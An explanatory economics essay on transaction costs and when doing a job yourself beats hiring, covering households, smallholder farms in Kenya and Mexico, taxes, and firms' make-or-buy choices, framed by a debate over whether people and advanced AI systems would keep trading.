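# Transaction costs, doing it yourself, and whether people and machines would keep trading

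## What a deal costs, and when doing the job yourself is cheaper

A person who wants a room painted can hire a painter or do it herself. Many people do it themselves, even though a painter would be quicker and neater. Some like painting, and some have more time than money. But even a busy person who hates painting may be better off doing it herself, because hiring a painter means finding one, agreeing a price, explaining what she wants and checking the work. For one small room, that may take more hours than the painter saves her. The time, effort and money that an exchange takes beyond the price are its *transaction cost*. *Self-provision* means producing a good or service for your own use instead of buying it. It is the sensible choice when transaction costs are high enough, even if someone else could do the job itself more cheaply.

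This point bears on a newer dispute. Some economists and lawyers use an early nineteenth-century result about trade to argue that people could still have work to sell once AI systems do every task better than they do. The argument uses three terms. *Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative you give up when you use time or a resource. You have an *absolute advantage* at a task if you can do it with fewer inputs than someone else, and a *comparative advantage* if you can do it at a lower opportunity cost.

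One person can have the absolute advantage at a task while another has the comparative advantage. In a 2026 essay on AI, the economics website Econlib describes a master weaver in Lancashire in the 1800s who does everything better than his apprentice and twice as fast. He still leaves the bobbins to the apprentice, because winding them would take him away from the loom, where only he can keep the pace the merchant demands. The master therefore has the absolute advantage at both tasks, but the apprentice has the comparative advantage at winding. David Ricardo formalised the distinction in 1817, and the usual conclusion is that both parties do better when each specialises.

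### What goes into the cost of a deal

The economist Ronald Coase brought transaction costs into economics in 1937, calling them the cost of using the price mechanism. Coase (1988), in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, repeats his 1960 list of what a trader has to do: find out whom to deal with, tell people he wants to deal and on what terms, negotiate, draw up a contract, and inspect what he gets to make sure the other side keeps to the terms. Carl Dahlman later shortened the list to search and information, bargaining and decision, and policing and enforcement.

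The transaction costs of hired work can usefully be divided into five parts: search, bargaining, explaining, checking and enforcing. Coase does not list explaining separately, but it is worth counting separately here because a buyer of services has to describe something that does not exist yet, rather than point at it as a buyer of apples can.

Some of these costs, called *fixed costs of a deal*, are the same whatever the deal's size. Checking a builder's references, for example, takes about as long for a shelf as for a kitchen. *Proportional costs of a deal* are a share of the value traded, like a broker's commission. Fixed costs matter most for small, one-off jobs. They hardly matter to the master weaver, who finds his apprentice once, agrees terms once, teaches him the work once, and then gets years of bobbins. The Econlib essay does not count the hours of teaching, which may not matter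 much over a whole apprenticeship but would for a single afternoon of winding.

Economists disagree about what counts as a transaction cost. Allen's *Transaction Costs* (1999) traces two rival definitions. One covers the costs of trading across a market, and the other covers the costs of establishing and maintaining property rights anywhere, including inside a firm or a household. Allen attributes part of the confusion to Coase, who gave only examples. The first definition is the useful one for choosing between hiring someone and doing the job yourself, because under it only hiring has a transaction cost. Allen also reports a sceptic's complaint that transaction costs have come to include any cost that is convenient to cite and too elusive to examine. The complaint is fair, since "She did it herself, so the transaction cost must have been high" explains nothing unless someone can measure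 the hours or money independently.

### The rule, and Alice's tax return

The rule itself is short: hire only if the fee plus the transaction cost is less than the opportunity cost of doing the job yourself. Suppose an hour of your time is worth *w*, the job would take you *h* hours, the other party charges a fee *F*, and dealing with them takes *t* hours of your time plus an amount *c* in money. Then hiring pays when

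*F* + *c* + *wt* < *wh*.

The term *wt* is the *overhead*, the part of the transaction cost that comes from the hiring party's own time (or, for a machine, its computing power). The same *w* appears on both sides, so the more your time is worth, the more each minute of briefing also costs you.

In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that future AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue, because the gains from trade would give people and machines a reason to keep the peace. To show how the weaker party to a trade can still be worth hiring, they imagine Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant. Alice could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty would need an hour and charge $300. But Alice could earn $500 by spending that half hour on legal work, so she comes out $200 ahead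 by hiring Betty.

In the example, Alice spends no time finding Betty, sending her the papers, answering her questions or reading the finished return. Alice bills $1,000 an hour, so if dealing with Betty takes 12 minutes, the $200 gain from hiring her is gone, and at 20 minutes Alice loses about $133. (The 12-minute threshold follows from Salib and Goldstein's figures, but they do not calculate it themselves.) Twelve minutes is not long to find an accountant, let alone brief one. Alice could save a few minutes by not checking the return, but she would then risk an error, and the expected cost of that error also counts against hiring Betty.

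The threshold is less rigid than it looks, for three reasons.

Betty can lower her fee. Salib and Goldstein do not say what the hour is worth to her, but if she would do the return for $200 rather than lose the client, the deal is still worth making when arranging it takes up to 18 minutes of Alice's time. The transaction cost prevents the deal only if it exceeds the joint gain of both parties, and Alice's $200 gain at the going fee is only her share of that.

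Alice and Betty can also repeat the deal each year. Suppose it takes Alice 30 minutes in the first year, because Betty knows nothing about her affairs, and five minutes in every later year. Alice loses $300 in the first year and gains about $117 in each year after that, so she is ahead by the fourth return. Someone who expects to hire the same person again can rationally accept a loss on the first deal.

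The $1,000 an hour may also be the wrong value for Alice's time. Her opportunity cost is the value of what she would otherwise have done with the half hour, and if no client is waiting on a Sunday evening, that half hour is not worth $500. Even if arranging the deal were free and instant, Alice would gain from hiring Betty only if her time were worth more than $600 an hour, because she would be paying $300 to save half an hour. People with high hourly rates cannot sell every hour they have, which probably explains a good deal of the ordinary work they do for themselves.

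### Why the textbook result leaves the cost out

Salib and Goldstein took the standard theory in its simplest form, which already leaves out the cost of making a deal. Deardorff (2007), in *The Ricardian Model*, an encyclopedia essay, describes the model's most basic use as a comparison between no trade and "free and frictionless trade". Dornbusch, Fischer and Samuelson (1977), in *Comparative Advantage, Trade, and Payments in a Ricardian Model*, set out the version with a continuous range of goods that economists still use, and begin by assuming "zero transport costs and no other impediments to trade". Under that assumption, any difference in opportunity cost, however small, makes an exchange worthwhile.

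They then drop the assumption and suppose that goods shrink in transit, so that only a fraction *g* of each shipment arrives. A country now imports a good only if the foreign cost, divided by *g* to cover the loss, is still below its own. If *g* is 0.8, so that a fifth of every cargo is lost, each country makes for itself any good that costs the home country between 80% and 125% of what it costs abroad. Trade continues in goods with a wider cost gap. Deardorff makes the general point that trade stops in goods whose costs differ too little to overcome the barrier.

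It follows from the same model that the two countries trade only if the home country's relative advantage at its best good is more than 1/*g*² times its relative advantage at its worst. The *g* is squared because each country must have something to sell, and goods are lost in both directions. If a fifth of each shipment is lost, the ratio between the two advantages must be more than about 1.56. Below that, the countries don't trade, even though each has a comparative advantage in something.

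In the two-country, two-good model in *An Infra-marginal Analysis of the Ricardian Model* (Chen, Yang and Sachs, 1999), the economy moves in jumps as transaction costs fall, from self-sufficiency to a partial division of labour and then to a complete one. With three countries, one with high transaction costs may drop out of trade while the other two continue. This result counts against reading comparative advantage as a guarantee that everybody will find a trading partner.

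Deardorff shows that in the frictionless model, when one country is too small to satisfy the other's demand, prices settle at what they would have been in the large country without trade. The small country then takes the whole gain, and the large one neither gains nor loses. If dealing has a cost, the small country has to cover it out of its gain, much as Betty would by cutting her fee, because the large country loses nothing by walking away.

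Comparative advantage still means there is a gain from exchange, but whether that gain exceeds the cost of collecting it is an empirical question. Coase complained that economists analyse people swapping nuts for apples at the edge of a forest, which shows why there is a gain from trade but not how much trade there is or in which goods. He thought that neglecting transaction costs also hid the purpose of institutions. On his account, firms and markets both exist partly because they save on these costs. The organisers of medieval English fairs supplied security and ran a court on site to settle disputes. Modern commodity exchanges regulate trading hours, terms of settlement and members' duties in great detail, and Coase reads many of those rules as ways to reduce transaction costs. Institutions that people build therefore partly determine the cost of a deal, which depends heavily on whether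 a court or an exchange will enforce it.

### Three relations between people and machines

Courts are relevant to the question of machines because people use "trading with AI" for three different relations, and the machine itself would be a party to the deal in only one of them.

Someone who runs a freely downloadable AI model on her own computer is doing the job herself with a tool, as she would be if she used her own washing machine. She made a deal when she bought the equipment, but she doesn't make another each time she uses it. The time she spends writing instructions and checking the output is therefore part of the cost of doing the job herself, rather than a transaction cost.

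Or she can buy a machine's services from its owner, as a chatbot subscriber does, or a firm that pays for an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. She pays a company and contracts with it, so if something goes wrong, her dispute is with people rather than the machine. All of her overhead still counts as a transaction cost.

The remaining possibility is an AI that holds property and makes its own contracts. It could be in Alice's position, and would weigh a person's fee, plus its own overhead in computing power, against what it would give up by doing the work itself. Most of the debate over whether advanced AI would keep trading with people concerns this relation or something close to it.

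Of the three relations, only the first two exist today. According to Salib and Goldstein, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them and cannot write enforceable contracts. Anyone who makes a deal with an AI system can break it without penalty, and the company that owns the system can take anything of value it gains from the deal.

Recent American law mostly goes in the same direction. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system has been unable to plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (Public Radio Tulsa, 2026) covers a bill whose sponsor compares AI to a hammer, and lists Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri as states where similar measures have passed or are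 under consideration. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports a similar proposal in Kentucky.

Delaware is considering an exception. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal for a legal entity through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a supervised trial scheme. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the law firm Fasken, gives the details. The "Artificial Intelligence Company" would need no directors or employees, and it would have to tell business partners that they are dealing with an autonomous entity. The bill is not yet law, and the legislature does not return until January 2027. Even if it passes, the AI would manage the company but not own it. Each company would need a member, either a human or another company, to put up the capital and hold something like an owner's stake, so anyone dealing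 with the AI would still be dealing indirectly with that member.

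## Why households and farms provide for themselves

Households and small farms decide every day whether to buy something or make it themselves, so economists had plenty of evidence on self-provision long before anyone asked how an AI would choose. Some of it is about how families decide to spend their time. Most of the rest is about farmers in poor countries, many of whom grow their own food and barely react when crop prices rise.

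### The household as a small factory

*A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965), by the economist Gary Becker, argues that the full cost of an activity is the price of the goods plus the forgone value of the time. A meal or a night at the theatre takes time that the customer could often have spent earning money, but Becker complained that his colleagues counted only the market price. He thought the omission mattered a great deal, because people in most countries by then worked less than a third of the hours in a week. Heckman (2015), in *Introduction to A Theory of the Allocation of Time by Gary Becker*, credits the article with laying the foundations for the study of household production, meaning the goods and services that households make for themselves.

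Becker treats the household as a "small factory" that combines bought goods with its own time. If a dinner takes *h* hours and goods worth *m*, and an hour is worth *w*, its full cost is *m* + *wh*. Suppose a home-cooked dinner takes $8 of ingredients and 75 minutes of shopping, cooking and washing up, while a restaurant dinner costs $28 and takes 45 minutes of travelling and waiting. Cooking saves $20 but takes half an hour longer, so it is cheaper for anyone whose time is worth less than $40 an hour.

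People often give up less by spending an hour on something other than work at weekends, as Alice the tax lawyer would on a Sunday evening with no client waiting. Becker notes that a shipping line advertised to businessmen that its five-day Atlantic crossing always included a weekend. People without jobs also give up less, which he thought helped explain why they fish, watch television and go to school more.

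People can do more for themselves even as they earn more. Becker's best example is shaving. In the 1920s, shaves were still an important part of American barbers' sales. By the 1950s, barbershop shaves had almost disappeared, because men had bought safety razors and electric razors and were shaving at home, which saved them the journey, the wait and some of the shaving time.

Higher wages would not have sent those men back to the barber. If going to the barber takes longer than shaving yourself, he is a bad choice even if he works for nothing, and a rise in the value of your time makes him a worse one. A higher wage favours hiring someone only when the overhead takes less time than doing the job yourself. Becker suggests that the growing value of time has led households to do more for themselves, to save on travelling and waiting.

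The shaving example also shows that statistics can easily leave out self-provision. Conventional measures showed little growth in barbers' productivity after 1929, but Becker suspected that a measure of all shaving, including at home, would have shown gains comparable to those for most goods.

### The price band

A farm that grows maize can also sell it. De Janvry, Fafchamps and Sadoulet (1991), in *Peasant Household Behaviour with Missing Markets*, modelled such farms to explain behaviour that other writers had attributed to motives peculiar to peasants. The important part of the model for self-provision is the *price band*, the gap between the total a buyer pays and the amount a seller keeps. Within this band, self-provision is the best choice.

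Suppose maize sells for 10 a bag at the nearest market, and the buyer and seller each spend another 3 per bag on transport, haggling and lost time. A buyer then pays 13 in total and a seller keeps 7. A farm that can grow a bag for 12 should grow its own, even though the market price is 10, because buying a bag would cost 13. A farm that can grow a bag for 8 would lose 1 by selling it, even though the market price is higher than its cost. Only farms with costs below 7 sell, and only those with costs above 13 buy.

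The lower-cost farm could grow the other's maize for 4 less a bag, but getting each bag from one farm to the other through the market costs 6, so trade isn't worthwhile. It would be if the farms were neighbours and could deal directly at a cost of 1 each.

In the full version of the model, each extra bag costs more to grow than the last. In *Progress in the Modeling of Rural Households' Behavior under Market Failures*, de Janvry and Sadoulet describe a "shadow" price for each household, at which it would grow exactly as much as it wants to eat. The household trades only if that price lies outside the band. The shadow price depends on how much land the household has, how many people it feeds and what they like to eat, so two families in the same village can face the same market price and sensibly make opposite choices.

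The band also makes farms unresponsive to prices. With transaction costs of 3 on each side, the farm that grows maize at a cost of 12 stays self-sufficient at any market price between 9 and 15, and the farm that grows it at 8 stays self-sufficient between 5 and 11. A government that raises the price from 10 to 10.50 will get no extra maize from either farm.

So far the cost has been proportional, at 3 for every bag, but some costs are fixed. A farm that can grow maize for 5 a bag and would keep 7 after proportional costs gains 2 on each bag it sells. If a trip to market also costs 20 however much the cart carries, the farm has to sell more than 10 bags to profit from the trip, so a family with six spare bags stays at home. De Janvry and Sadoulet show that fixed costs widen the range of prices over which farms stay out of the market. They also show that a farm that does enter starts with a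 sizeable sale, because a small one would not cover the fixed cost.

Self-provision is rarely complete. According to the textbook chapter *Household Models*, a family may be self-sufficient in food or labour while it sells cash crops and buys fertiliser. But a missing market for one good affects what the family does in other markets. De Janvry and Sadoulet consider what happens when the price of a cash crop rises for a farm that cannot reliably buy food or hire workers. The family wants to plant more of the crop, but it can't take land away from food because it has to feed itself. It also doesn't want to work longer hours, since a higher income makes people want more rest. Output hardly changes, and an observer who sees only the cash crop price may conclude that the farmer does not care about money.

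Barrett (2008), in *Smallholder market participation*, describes the choice in Ricardo's terms. A household can grow maize, or it can grow coffee, sell it and buy maize. The market is therefore another way of producing maize, and the household should choose whichever way costs it least. Growing coffee means paying transaction costs twice, once to sell the coffee and once to buy the maize.

### What the costs amount to in Mexico and Kenya

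Farmers don't record their transaction costs, so economists have to infer them from what farmers do. Key, Sadoulet and de Janvry (2000), in *Transactions Costs and Agricultural Household Supply Response*, used data on Mexican maize growers who bought maize, sold it or did neither. They tested for fixed and proportional costs separately and found that both mattered.

Economists can separate the two because they affect different decisions. A proportional cost changes the effective price a farm faces, so it affects how much the farm grows and eats as well as whether it trades. A fixed cost affects whether the farm trades, but once the farm has decided to trade, the cost gives it no further reason to adjust its harvest, apart from making it a little poorer. A blogger's reading notes on the article, *Key, Sadoulet, De Janvry-AJAE-2000* (2010), add that the economists estimated the model's five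 equations by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed decisions most probable. The economists also assumed that the unexplained parts of the five equations were independent. That is a strong assumption, since a farmer who is unusually good at growing maize may well be unusually good at selling it.

The best-known estimates of these costs come from Kenya. In *Rural Infrastructure, Transactions Costs, and Marketed Surplus in Kenya*, Renkow, Hallstrom and Karanja (2001) studied 324 maize farmers and estimated that their fixed transaction costs were equivalent, on average, to a 28% tax on the maize they traded. The published version, *Rural infrastructure, transactions costs and market participation in Kenya* (2004), uses a sample of the same size but estimates 15%. In both versions, more isolated farms faced higher costs.

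The difference between 15% and 28% changes whether the two farms in the example should trade. If buyers and sellers each lost 28%, a buyer would pay 12.80 and a seller would keep 7.20, so both farms would stay self-sufficient. At 15%, a buyer would pay 11.50 and a seller would keep 8.50, so the farm with costs of 12 would buy and the farm with costs of 8 would sell. This is only an illustration, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small trade than of a large one, which an average doesn't show. But it does suggest caution about relying heavily on either number.

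Steffen and Yu used another method to study Kenyan maize farmers. They compared the price each farmer actually received or paid with an estimate of the best price available without transaction costs, and estimated those costs at 12–18%. The main influences were driving time, distance to market, education and whom the farmer was negotiating with. Their range fits the lower of the two earlier figures, but the match may be partly coincidence, since Renkow and colleagues measured only fixed costs. A method based on actual prices may also understate transaction costs, because maize has a recorded price only if somebody traded it, and the farms with the highest costs are the most likely to have stayed out of the market.

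In every survey Barrett compares in his review of eastern and southern Africa, only a minority of farms sold staple grains. The highest share was 45%, for maize in Zimbabwe in 1984–85. Better-off households and those on better land sold more often. Barrett also describes a second set of costs, for trade between the local market and the rest of the world. Because of these costs, a remote village may trade maize among its own households and still be cut off from world prices.

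Higher prices seem to do little to bring farms into the market. *Smallholder market participation under transactions costs*, another study of Kenyan maize, finds that the price of maize had no effect on whether farms entered the market as sellers, although farms that already sold supplied more when the price was higher. On the band model, a big enough price rise should draw some farms in, so perhaps the price differences in the data were too small to move farms past the edge of the band. The same study finds that selling in groups helps reduce transaction costs. One reason, from the earlier arithmetic, is that four families with six spare bags each can share one cart and gain from the trip, even though none of them could afford it alone.

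### Other reasons to stay out of the market

Transaction costs are only part of the explanation. Some Kenyan farmers sell maize cheaply after the harvest and buy it back months later at a much higher price, which a simple price band does not easily explain. In one sample from western Kenya that Barrett describes, nearly 30% of farms were net sellers at harvest, and 62% of those were net buyers a few months later. Storage losses and ordinary impatience seem far too small to account for the price difference. Barrett argues that people who cannot borrow use the grain market in place of a bank. A high volume of trade can therefore reflect a lack of credit rather than low transaction costs.

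Growing your own food is also a form of insurance. When maize becomes expensive, a family that grows its own is protected because the value of its harvest rises with the price of its food. Kurosaki and Fafchamps studied villages in Pakistan where farmers grew animal feed partly to avoid depending on an unpredictable feed market. They estimated that the price risk alone cut the area planted with basmati rice by 20% and left households 9% worse off. De Janvry and Sadoulet, who report this estimate, found little other systematic evidence on the size of such effects.

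Hiring labour raises a similar problem, because the farmer has to supervise the workers. Relatives may need less watching, and their time may be worth less than the going wage if they can't easily find other jobs. De Janvry and Sadoulet argue that small farms therefore put more family labour into each field, and they use this to explain why small farms in many places get higher yields per hectare than large ones. They admit that differences in soil, technique and measurement could also explain part of the pattern.

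Families who provide for themselves are making the best choice they have, but they would be better off if trading cost less. Barrett calls self-provision a poverty trap. Families with little to sell cannot save for better tools or pay the taxes that would build a road, and without better tools and a road, they still have little to sell.

### Taxes put a similar wedge into the choice

A tax on earnings also makes a buyer pay more than the seller keeps. Suppose a homeowner and a painter each lose half of their earnings to tax, and would paint a wall equally fast. To take home $20 for an hour's work, the painter has to charge $40, and the homeowner has to earn $80 before tax to pay him. Her hourly pay before tax therefore has to be four times his hourly take-home pay for an hour of her work to buy an hour of his. With tax rates *a* and *b*, the multiple is 1/((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)), which is about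 two if both rates are 30%.

If the homeowner earns $60 an hour and there are no taxes, she pays the painter $20, works the extra hour and ends up $40 ahead. With the taxes, the painter's fee is $40, but she takes home only $30 from an extra hour of work, so she does the painting herself. She would do so as long as the job, which takes the painter an hour, took her less than an hour and twenty minutes.

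For her the tax has the same effect as a transaction cost, but not for society. Nobody else gains the hour she spends looking for a painter, whereas if the painter pays $20 in tax, the government can spend it on a school or return it to taxpayers. The tax payment itself is a transfer, though collecting taxes takes some resources.

The loss to society comes from deals that the tax prevents. In the example, someone would have paid $60 for the homeowner's hour, and the painter would have given up an hour of his own for $20. When she does the job herself, the wall still gets painted, but society is $40 worse off and the government collects no tax on either hour. A subsidy can undo this loss by cancelling the tax, but it cannot recover an hour spent searching, because that hour is used up no matter who pays for it.

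A higher income tax pushes people towards activities that take a lot of their own time. Becker noted that a government could offset this by subsidising the goods used in other activities, or by taxing the goods used in the time-consuming ones. Sweden introduced a subsidy for bought household services in 2007. The RUT deduction, named after the Swedish words for cleaning, maintenance and laundry, cuts the customer's tax bill by half the labour cost of services such as house cleaning, up to a limit. Finland has a similar tax credit.

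If a cleaner has the same pay and tax rate as the painter, a 50% subsidy reduces the customer's bill from $40 to $20. The customer now has to earn twice the cleaner's take-home pay rather than four times, so the woman on $60 an hour hires the cleaner. The subsidy costs the government $20, which is what the cleaner pays in tax. The government gains only if the customer spends the hour she saves on paid work, or if the scheme gets cleaners to declare jobs they used to do for cash. If she would have hired the cleaner anyway, the subsidy only gives her $20.

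Long-run data give some reason to doubt that the extra paid work would follow. *On the Allocation of Time* compares the hours that working-age people in the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom spent on paid work, housework and leisure between 1960 and 2010. Changes in leisure offset most of the change in paid hours, while time spent on housework changed little by comparison. Of the four countries, France had the largest fall in paid hours and the largest rise in leisure. The paper describes this pattern as at odds with standard theory.

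The pattern may be less of a problem for Becker's own version. He argued that if people become more productive at home and at work at the same rate, they have no new reason to move tasks from one to the other. Washing machines and supermarkets did raise productivity at home. National averages over fifty years also don't show how a particular family would respond to a cheaper cleaner. Still, they are a reason not to assume that someone who hires a cleaner for an hour will spend an extra hour at paid work.

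### Perhaps people just like doing it

Some might object that people cook, garden and paint because they enjoy it. The theory can easily include enjoyment: if painting for an hour gives the homeowner $15 worth of pleasure, the hour costs her $15 less. But enjoyment can then be used to explain any choice. Someone who paints her own room to avoid $30 worth of bother makes the same choice as someone who gets $30 worth of pleasure from painting, and an economist who sees only the painted room cannot tell them apart. The sceptic's complaint about unmeasured transaction costs applies equally to unmeasured tastes.

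Becker asked whether commuting or a business lunch was work, leisure or both, but he left the question open and decided that economists could manage without a definition of leisure. One later method of valuing home production relies on the assumption that an hour of housework is as pleasant or unpleasant as an hour of paid work. This may be reasonable for laundry, but it is a poor assumption for activities like baking with your children.

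A better approach is to look for cases where the cost changed and tastes probably did not. The shift from barbers to shaving at home is a fairly convincing case, because it is unlikely that a generation of American men began to enjoy shaving themselves just as good razors came on the market. The Kenyan finding that costs rise with isolation is weaker evidence, since isolated farmers may differ from other farmers in many ways, including how much they value growing their own food. Unemployed people have more time for household jobs but also less money, so changes in their behaviour reflect both.

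De Janvry and Sadoulet describe a broader version of this objection, from a school of anthropologists associated with Karl Polanyi. These anthropologists held that ritual and traditional needs governed peasant life and that economic reasoning could not explain it. De Janvry and Sadoulet reply that ordinary economic calculation produces the same behaviour once the model includes the missing markets. That is a good answer to the claim that economics cannot explain such farms, but it doesn't show that custom plays no part, because two explanations can fit the same facts.

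A sharper test is whether the make-up of a family affects how much labour its farm uses. If a farmer could hire and sell labour freely at the going wage, the number of workers on his fields would depend on his land and on prices, not on how many grown sons he had. *Farms, Families, and Markets* follows households in Central Java over several years and finds that family make-up does affect farm labour, which earlier work on Java had not been able to detect. The result is evidence against complete markets, although families who prefer to work their own land would produce much the same pattern.

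LaFave, Peet and Thomas (2020), in *Farm Profits, Prices and Household Behavior*, make it harder to argue that households provide for themselves because they prefer to. They studied what farm households consume rather than how many people work in the fields, and found behaviour consistent with complete markets among larger farmers but not among small ones. If a preference for self-reliance were responsible, larger farmers would mostly have to lack it. A fixed cost would explain the difference more simply, because a large farm can spread it over more sacks, although larger farmers probably also find it easier to borrow.

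## Why firms make some things and buy others

A carmaker that needs door panels can stamp them in its own factory or buy them from a supplier. Economists call this the *make-or-buy decision*, and a farm makes much the same choice when it grows or buys maize. Poor roads and missing markets are a large part of why farms provide for themselves, but companies in rich countries with good roads and courts also do a lot for themselves. In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, Lafontaine and Slade (2007) estimate from American census data that transactions inside firms are worth about as much as transactions across markets.

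### Coase's question

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. Economists in the 1930s often described the economy as running itself through prices, with workers moving to better-paid trades without anyone telling them to. Inside a company, however, a worker changes departments because a manager orders him to. Production without an employer was possible but unusual. In the Lancashire cotton industry, for example, a weaver could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit.

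Coase argued that firms save on transaction costs. An employer replaces many separate contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow directions, within limits, in return for a wage. The employer doesn't have to specify in January what the worker will need to do in June. Coase thought this mattered more for labour than for goods, since a buyer of goods can usually settle the main details in advance.

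Coase considered other explanations and found them weak. If firms existed because people liked taking orders, workers would accept lower pay to have a boss, but people more often value being their own boss. If people's liking for giving orders were the reason, managers would pay to manage rather than be paid. The economist Frank Knight had argued that firms arise from uncertainty, because the person who guarantees other people's incomes will insist on directing their work. Coase replied that contractors are often guaranteed a sum for a job without anyone directing them. He thought sales taxes would make firms larger, because they fall on sales between firms but not on transfers within one, but he doubted that they had brought firms into existence.

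Firms save on the costs of using the market, yet one giant firm doesn't produce everything. Coase's main explanation is that as a firm takes on more, each extra task costs more to manage and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction itself costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise.

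Suppose production costs are the same everywhere, and buying any task from outside adds $50 in transaction costs. Organising the first task in-house costs $10, the second $14, and each later task $4 more than the one before. The firm does ten tasks itself and is indifferent about the eleventh, which costs $50 to organise. If the telephone then halves the cost of dealing with outsiders to $25, the firm should keep only four tasks. But if the telephone also halves the cost of organising each task inside, the firm should stay as it was.

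Coase noted in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of using the market and the cost of organizing work inside a firm, so their effect on the size of firms depends on which cost they change more. The same is true of AI agents that search and bargain for a company, because managers can also use them to run their own departments.

### How a supplier and a customer can trap each other

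Coase's rule gives limited guidance on which tasks a firm should keep. The economist Oliver Williamson and others gave a more specific answer from the 1970s onwards, based on investments that are worth much more with one trading partner than with any other.

Suppose a supplier makes 100,000 door panels for one model of car. Each panel costs $10 in steel and labour. The supplier also needs $600,000 worth of dies, the shaped metal tools that press the panels, and these dies can't be used for any other model. It has to charge at least $16 a panel to break even. Several suppliers bid for the work, and the carmaker agrees to pay the winner $17 a panel.

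Once the supplier has bought the dies, it is in a much weaker position. The dies would fetch only $50,000 as scrap, so the supplier is better off making panels at any price above $10.50 than stopping. But the carmaker also depends on the supplier, because it has designed the car around these panels. If buying them elsewhere at short notice would cost $25 each, the supplier can push for a price close to that. Competition kept the price near $16 before the investment, but afterwards the two companies could settle on any price between $10.50 and $25.

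A contract that fixed the price at $17 would protect both companies if it covered every possibility. But the carmaker may redesign the door, the price of steel may double, or the car may sell badly. Nobody can foresee every such event, and even writing down the foreseeable ones is expensive. When something happens that the contract doesn't cover, the companies have to renegotiate, and each can use the occasion to demand better terms, which economists call *hold-up*. Haggling takes time even if the price ends up back at $17, and a supplier that expects trouble will ask for more money at the start.

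The carmaker can avoid this by buying the dies and stamping the panels itself. But Lafontaine and Slade note that theories of this kind often don't explain why hold-up should disappear inside a company, and that employees with specialised training can also hold up their employer. They still think the problem is probably smaller inside a firm, since managers can give orders.

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a rival theory based on how ownership affects people's willingness to invest. Suppose the owner of a stamping business that supplies a carmaker could make an improvement worth $100,000 if the two keep working together, but only $40,000 if he had to serve someone else. If they split the gains from working together equally, he gets $70,000, which is the $40,000 he could have had anyway plus half of the other $60,000. If the carmaker owned the business and he could take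 none of the improvement's value elsewhere, he would get only $50,000, half of the full $100,000. So if the improvement cost him $60,000, he would make it as an owner but not as an employee. But the carmaker has more reason to invest when it owns the business, so the best arrangement depends on whose investment matters more.

### What firms actually do

Williamson's theory implies that firms should more often make an input themselves when it requires specialised investment, when it is complex, and when conditions are uncertain. Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, ran an early test on the American car industry. They used a probit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how a part's features change the probability that the carmaker produces it in-house. They were mainly interested in industrial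 know-how and the cost of transferring it to another company, which is close to what the first section called the cost of explaining. Carmakers were more likely to make parts that took more engineering effort to design, and also parts that were specific to one firm.

Scott Masten used the same method on aerospace parts in 1984. According to Lafontaine and Slade, he found that firms were more likely to make highly specialised parts and complex parts in-house. They were also more likely to do so when it was important for the two stages of production to be close together, but this effect was too weak to distinguish from chance.

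Lafontaine and Slade collected these results and those of many later studies. The table shows how many studies they list for each kind of specialised investment, with the number of statistically significant results in brackets. Some studies appear in more than one row.

| What ties the investment to one partner | Studies | In-house production more likely | In-house production less likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
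| Equipment | 5 | 5 (3) | 0 |
| Skills and know-how | 7 | 6 (6) | 1 (1) |
| Capacity built for one customer | 3 | 3 (2) | 0 |
| Location | 3 | 2 (1) | 1 (0) |
| Timing | 4 | 4 (3) | 0 |

The significant result for location comes from power stations built at the mouths of coal mines. The timing studies cover industries such as naval shipbuilding, where a late component can hold up the rest of the work. The one significant result opposite to the prediction comes from footwear, and concerns whether manufacturers own shops rather than make their own inputs. Lafontaine and Slade call the weight of the evidence "overwhelming" for dealings between manufacturers and their suppliers.

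The direction of the results is certainly consistent, but I would put less weight on them than that word suggests.

Most of the studies measure specialisation by interviewing or surveying managers, and a manager who knows that her company makes a part may be more likely to call it specialised. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a company that already makes a part is freer to give it an unusual design. Lafontaine and Slade describe a similar problem with petrol stations, which often change from full service to self-service at the same time as they change from an independent dealer to company operation, so it is hard to know which decision led to the other.

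Most studies also test specialised investment and incomplete contracts separately, although the theory is about the two combined. Specialised dies, for example, cause no trouble if the contract covers everything. Masten was one of the few researchers who tested specialisation and complexity together, and the few studies that do this support the theory.

### Factories that send each other nothing

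A company that owns both a steel mill and a car factory may not use the mill to supply the factory. In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) studied companies across the goods-producing sectors of the American economy that own plants at successive stages of production. They found that about half of the plants at the earlier stage reported no shipments to their company's plants at the later stage.

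Atalay and colleagues suggest that common ownership helps companies move intangible inputs, such as know-how, between their plants. This could explain why a company owns two plants that deliver nothing to each other, which hold-up over deliveries cannot easily explain.

This does not overturn the earlier studies. Monteverde and Teece examined who made particular car parts, while Atalay and colleagues examined what moves between plants with the same owner. A carmaker may well stamp its own doors to avoid hold-up and own other plants for different reasons. Still, the finding means that common ownership is poor evidence that a company supplies itself, because it can own a potential supplier and buy the input from someone else.

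### Can transaction costs explain everything?

A defender of transaction costs could reply that companies share know-how internally because it is expensive to sell. This may be true, but it shows how easily the theory can be fitted to an awkward result. Its defenders can say the company was avoiding the cost of trading goods if goods move between its plants, and the cost of trading knowledge if they don't. The sceptic's complaint from the first section, that a cost nobody has measured can be used to explain any decision after the fact, applies here too.

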